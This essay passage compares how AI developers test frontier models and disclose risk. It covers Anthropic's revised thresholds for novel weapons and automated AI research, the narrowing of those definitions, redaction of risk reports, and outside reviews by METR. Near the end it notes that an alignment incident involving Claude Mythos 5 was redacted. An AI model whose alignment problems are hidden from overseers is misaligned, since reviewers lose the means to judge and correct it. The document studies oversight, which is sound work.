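Anthropic's argument about a unilateral pause is somewhat persuasive, but in making it the company also concedes that a developer's response to a dangerous result depends on its rivals. Stuart Russell, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, says more strongly that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. OpenAI's recent releases don't clearly support this claim, because the company added safeguards to its Critical models and argued that they were sufficient.

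Deadlines can also make tests worse. Anthropic (2026) reports that in 2024 it finished one round of evaluations three days late so that staff could improve their elicitation. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced staff to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. The longer interval allows better work, but a model can improve a great deal in six months.

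Developers can reply that they publish findings that make them look bad. OpenAI rated its own models High and Critical, and Anthropic disclosed a serious lapse in its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters had not covered contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic's review found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company raised its February estimate of the risk from very low to low and warned that there might be similar problems it didn't know about.

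These disclosures are evidence of candour. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says he had been sceptical of such reports, but the amount Anthropic revealed voluntarily persuaded him of their value. But outsiders can't know how many unfavourable findings a company withheld. A bad rating is also easier to admit when it no longer stops a release. OpenAI could rate GPT-6 Astra Critical and still sell it, whereas a company that had promised to pause at that level would have had much more to lose by giving the same rating.

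Every company in the comparison faces commercial pressure, so that pressure alone can't explain the differences in quality. The companies also differ in who can resist it. Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously, and at least one recipient of these reports does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leadership can overrule it. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI's framework named no decision-maker and no advisory or audit body. Better oversight may lead to better tests, but the two may also occur together because managers who care about safety would probably want both.

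### An immature science

Even a careful developer has no agreed standard to follow. Tests become saturated soon after publication, and experts disagree about what a high score means. When Anthropic (2026) introduced its new policy in February, it said its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, quick tests could no longer show whether the risk was low or high. Longer studies didn't settle the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time the studies finished.

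In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance because it thought they might miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. It instead required an overall argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. As a result, outsiders can't tell beforehand which test results would lead Anthropic to conclude that a model is too close to a threshold. The Future of Life Institute has urged Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

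The state of the science explains why the best companies reach different conclusions from similar results, but not why some companies publish almost nothing, since they could all use the same public tests and methods. It also doesn't fully excuse vague thresholds. OpenAI published numerical thresholds for its newer biology tests of GPT-6 Astra, while acknowledging how hard they were to set. Even a provisional number is more useful than a precise-sounding phrase, because others can check and criticise it.

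### Anthropic's revised thresholds

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report used revised thresholds for AI research and novel weapons. The changes had taken effect between April and July, and they show how difficult it is to tell whether a developer is correcting a threshold for good reason or for its own convenience.

#### Novel weapons

Until May, a model crossed this threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, obtain and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since 26 May, the model must provide more help, enough to stand in for scarce experts, but the weapons need only be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

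Anthropic described the new wording as a clarification of what it had always meant. It said its earlier arguments that models fell below the old threshold would also work for the new one. The Next Web objects that Anthropic now says its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, yet still places them below the threshold. The reported statement doesn't prove that the models would have crossed the old threshold, because that threshold required a much more destructive weapon.

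Mowshowitz considers a model replacing an expert a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic was uncertain how much the model might speed up weapons development by people who already have the expertise. Because these people don't need a model to replace an expert, it could help them considerably without clearly meeting the new definition.

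#### Automated AI research

A model now crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. The revisions mainly concern the second condition. The February wording could have meant either that researchers had become twice as productive or that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the latter.

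Doubling the pace has a larger effect than it may seem. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, for a gain of

9 × 9 = 81 times.

In July, Anthropic added that the pace of progress must be double both what it would have expected and the fastest sustained pace it had seen without much help from AI. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the usual pace, cutting a year's gain from ninefold to threefold. If AI tools then doubled the pace, the gain would return to ninefold. The model would not cross the threshold, because progress would be no faster than usual.

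Anthropic defends this result by saying that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. If other obstacles keep cancelling out AI's contribution, progress may continue at its old rate. This reasoning is coherent, but the obstacles might not last. If the chip shortage ended, progress could accelerate suddenly, with AI already doing much of the work. Even at an ordinary pace, people might find it harder to supervise research that depends so heavily on AI.

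In November, METR still found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the revised threshold.

#### Reasons to distrust the changes

Mowshowitz takes the thresholds seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, he expects Anthropic or another leading company to change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects a company to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He accepts that companies sometimes need to relax their rules, but wants them to require much stronger reasons for doing so, especially when a release is near. Otherwise a commitment offers little protection when the company is most tempted to break it.

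The timing gives this criticism some support, because Anthropic changed the novel weapons threshold only weeks before it released Claude Mythos 5. But it published the old and new wording side by side and explained the change, which makes a hidden motive less likely. Readers could judge the effect more easily if Anthropic assessed its next few models against both versions. Mowshowitz himself thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have seemed good so far.

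### Secrecy

Developers have good reason to withhold some details of biology and hacking tests, because a complete account could help an attacker. But withholding details can also hide weak questions, poor elicitation or a conclusion that doesn't follow. Readers who see only the redacted version can't tell whether it hides any of these problems.

Companies also withhold information for other reasons. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact risk reports to comply with the law or to protect intellectual property, the public or privacy. Of these reasons, only protecting the public directly concerns hazardous information. In its pilot report on sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) withheld some commercially sensitive text because it thought the public benefit did not justify publishing it. That decision may have been right, but the company was weighing its own interests against the public's.

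One compromise is to publish a redacted report and show the rest to a reviewer. For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Under its current policy, Anthropic also promises to disclose the existence of each redaction and aims to give a short reason for it. In a full outside review, the reviewer must also consider whether the missing text matters to any disagreement with the company, so readers can learn that a redaction hides something important without learning what it is.

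Reviewers can make clearer where non-public evidence influenced their conclusions, as METR tries to do in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Because Anthropic planned to revise the report, METR published this review alongside its original one, and METR recommended that people read the original review. Both reviews include an appendix on how they differ.

Employees provide another check, because Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 of them, who can object if the public version is misleading. Until July it promised to share the full report with all staff who had regular clearance, but it narrowed the promise because the company was growing and some information was very sensitive. A serious problem would still be hard to hide with 200 people reading the full report, though they all work for the company.

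The outside check has an important gap because Anthropic's policy automatically requires a full external review only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Changes to that threshold therefore also affect when a review is compulsory. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review earlier, but it had not done so for the August report when The Next Web covered it. METR later reviewed two sections of the report.

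The August report also shows how a company can withhold too much. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 compare the draft with internal records, and published the model's criticisms. One was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was especially informative about the model's alignment, when it could have described the incident in less detail. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. They gave readers a specific omission to ask about, though a model's assessment of its own developer is no substitute for an independent review.

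Security concerns are a much better explanation for withholding sample questions than for withholding results. OpenAI publishes scores, baselines and some thresholds for its biology tests but withholds the hazardous questions. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral could do the same if they have run such tests. Z.ai confirmed only that it had tested the released version of GLM-5. It could at least have named the dangers it tested for without helping an attacker.
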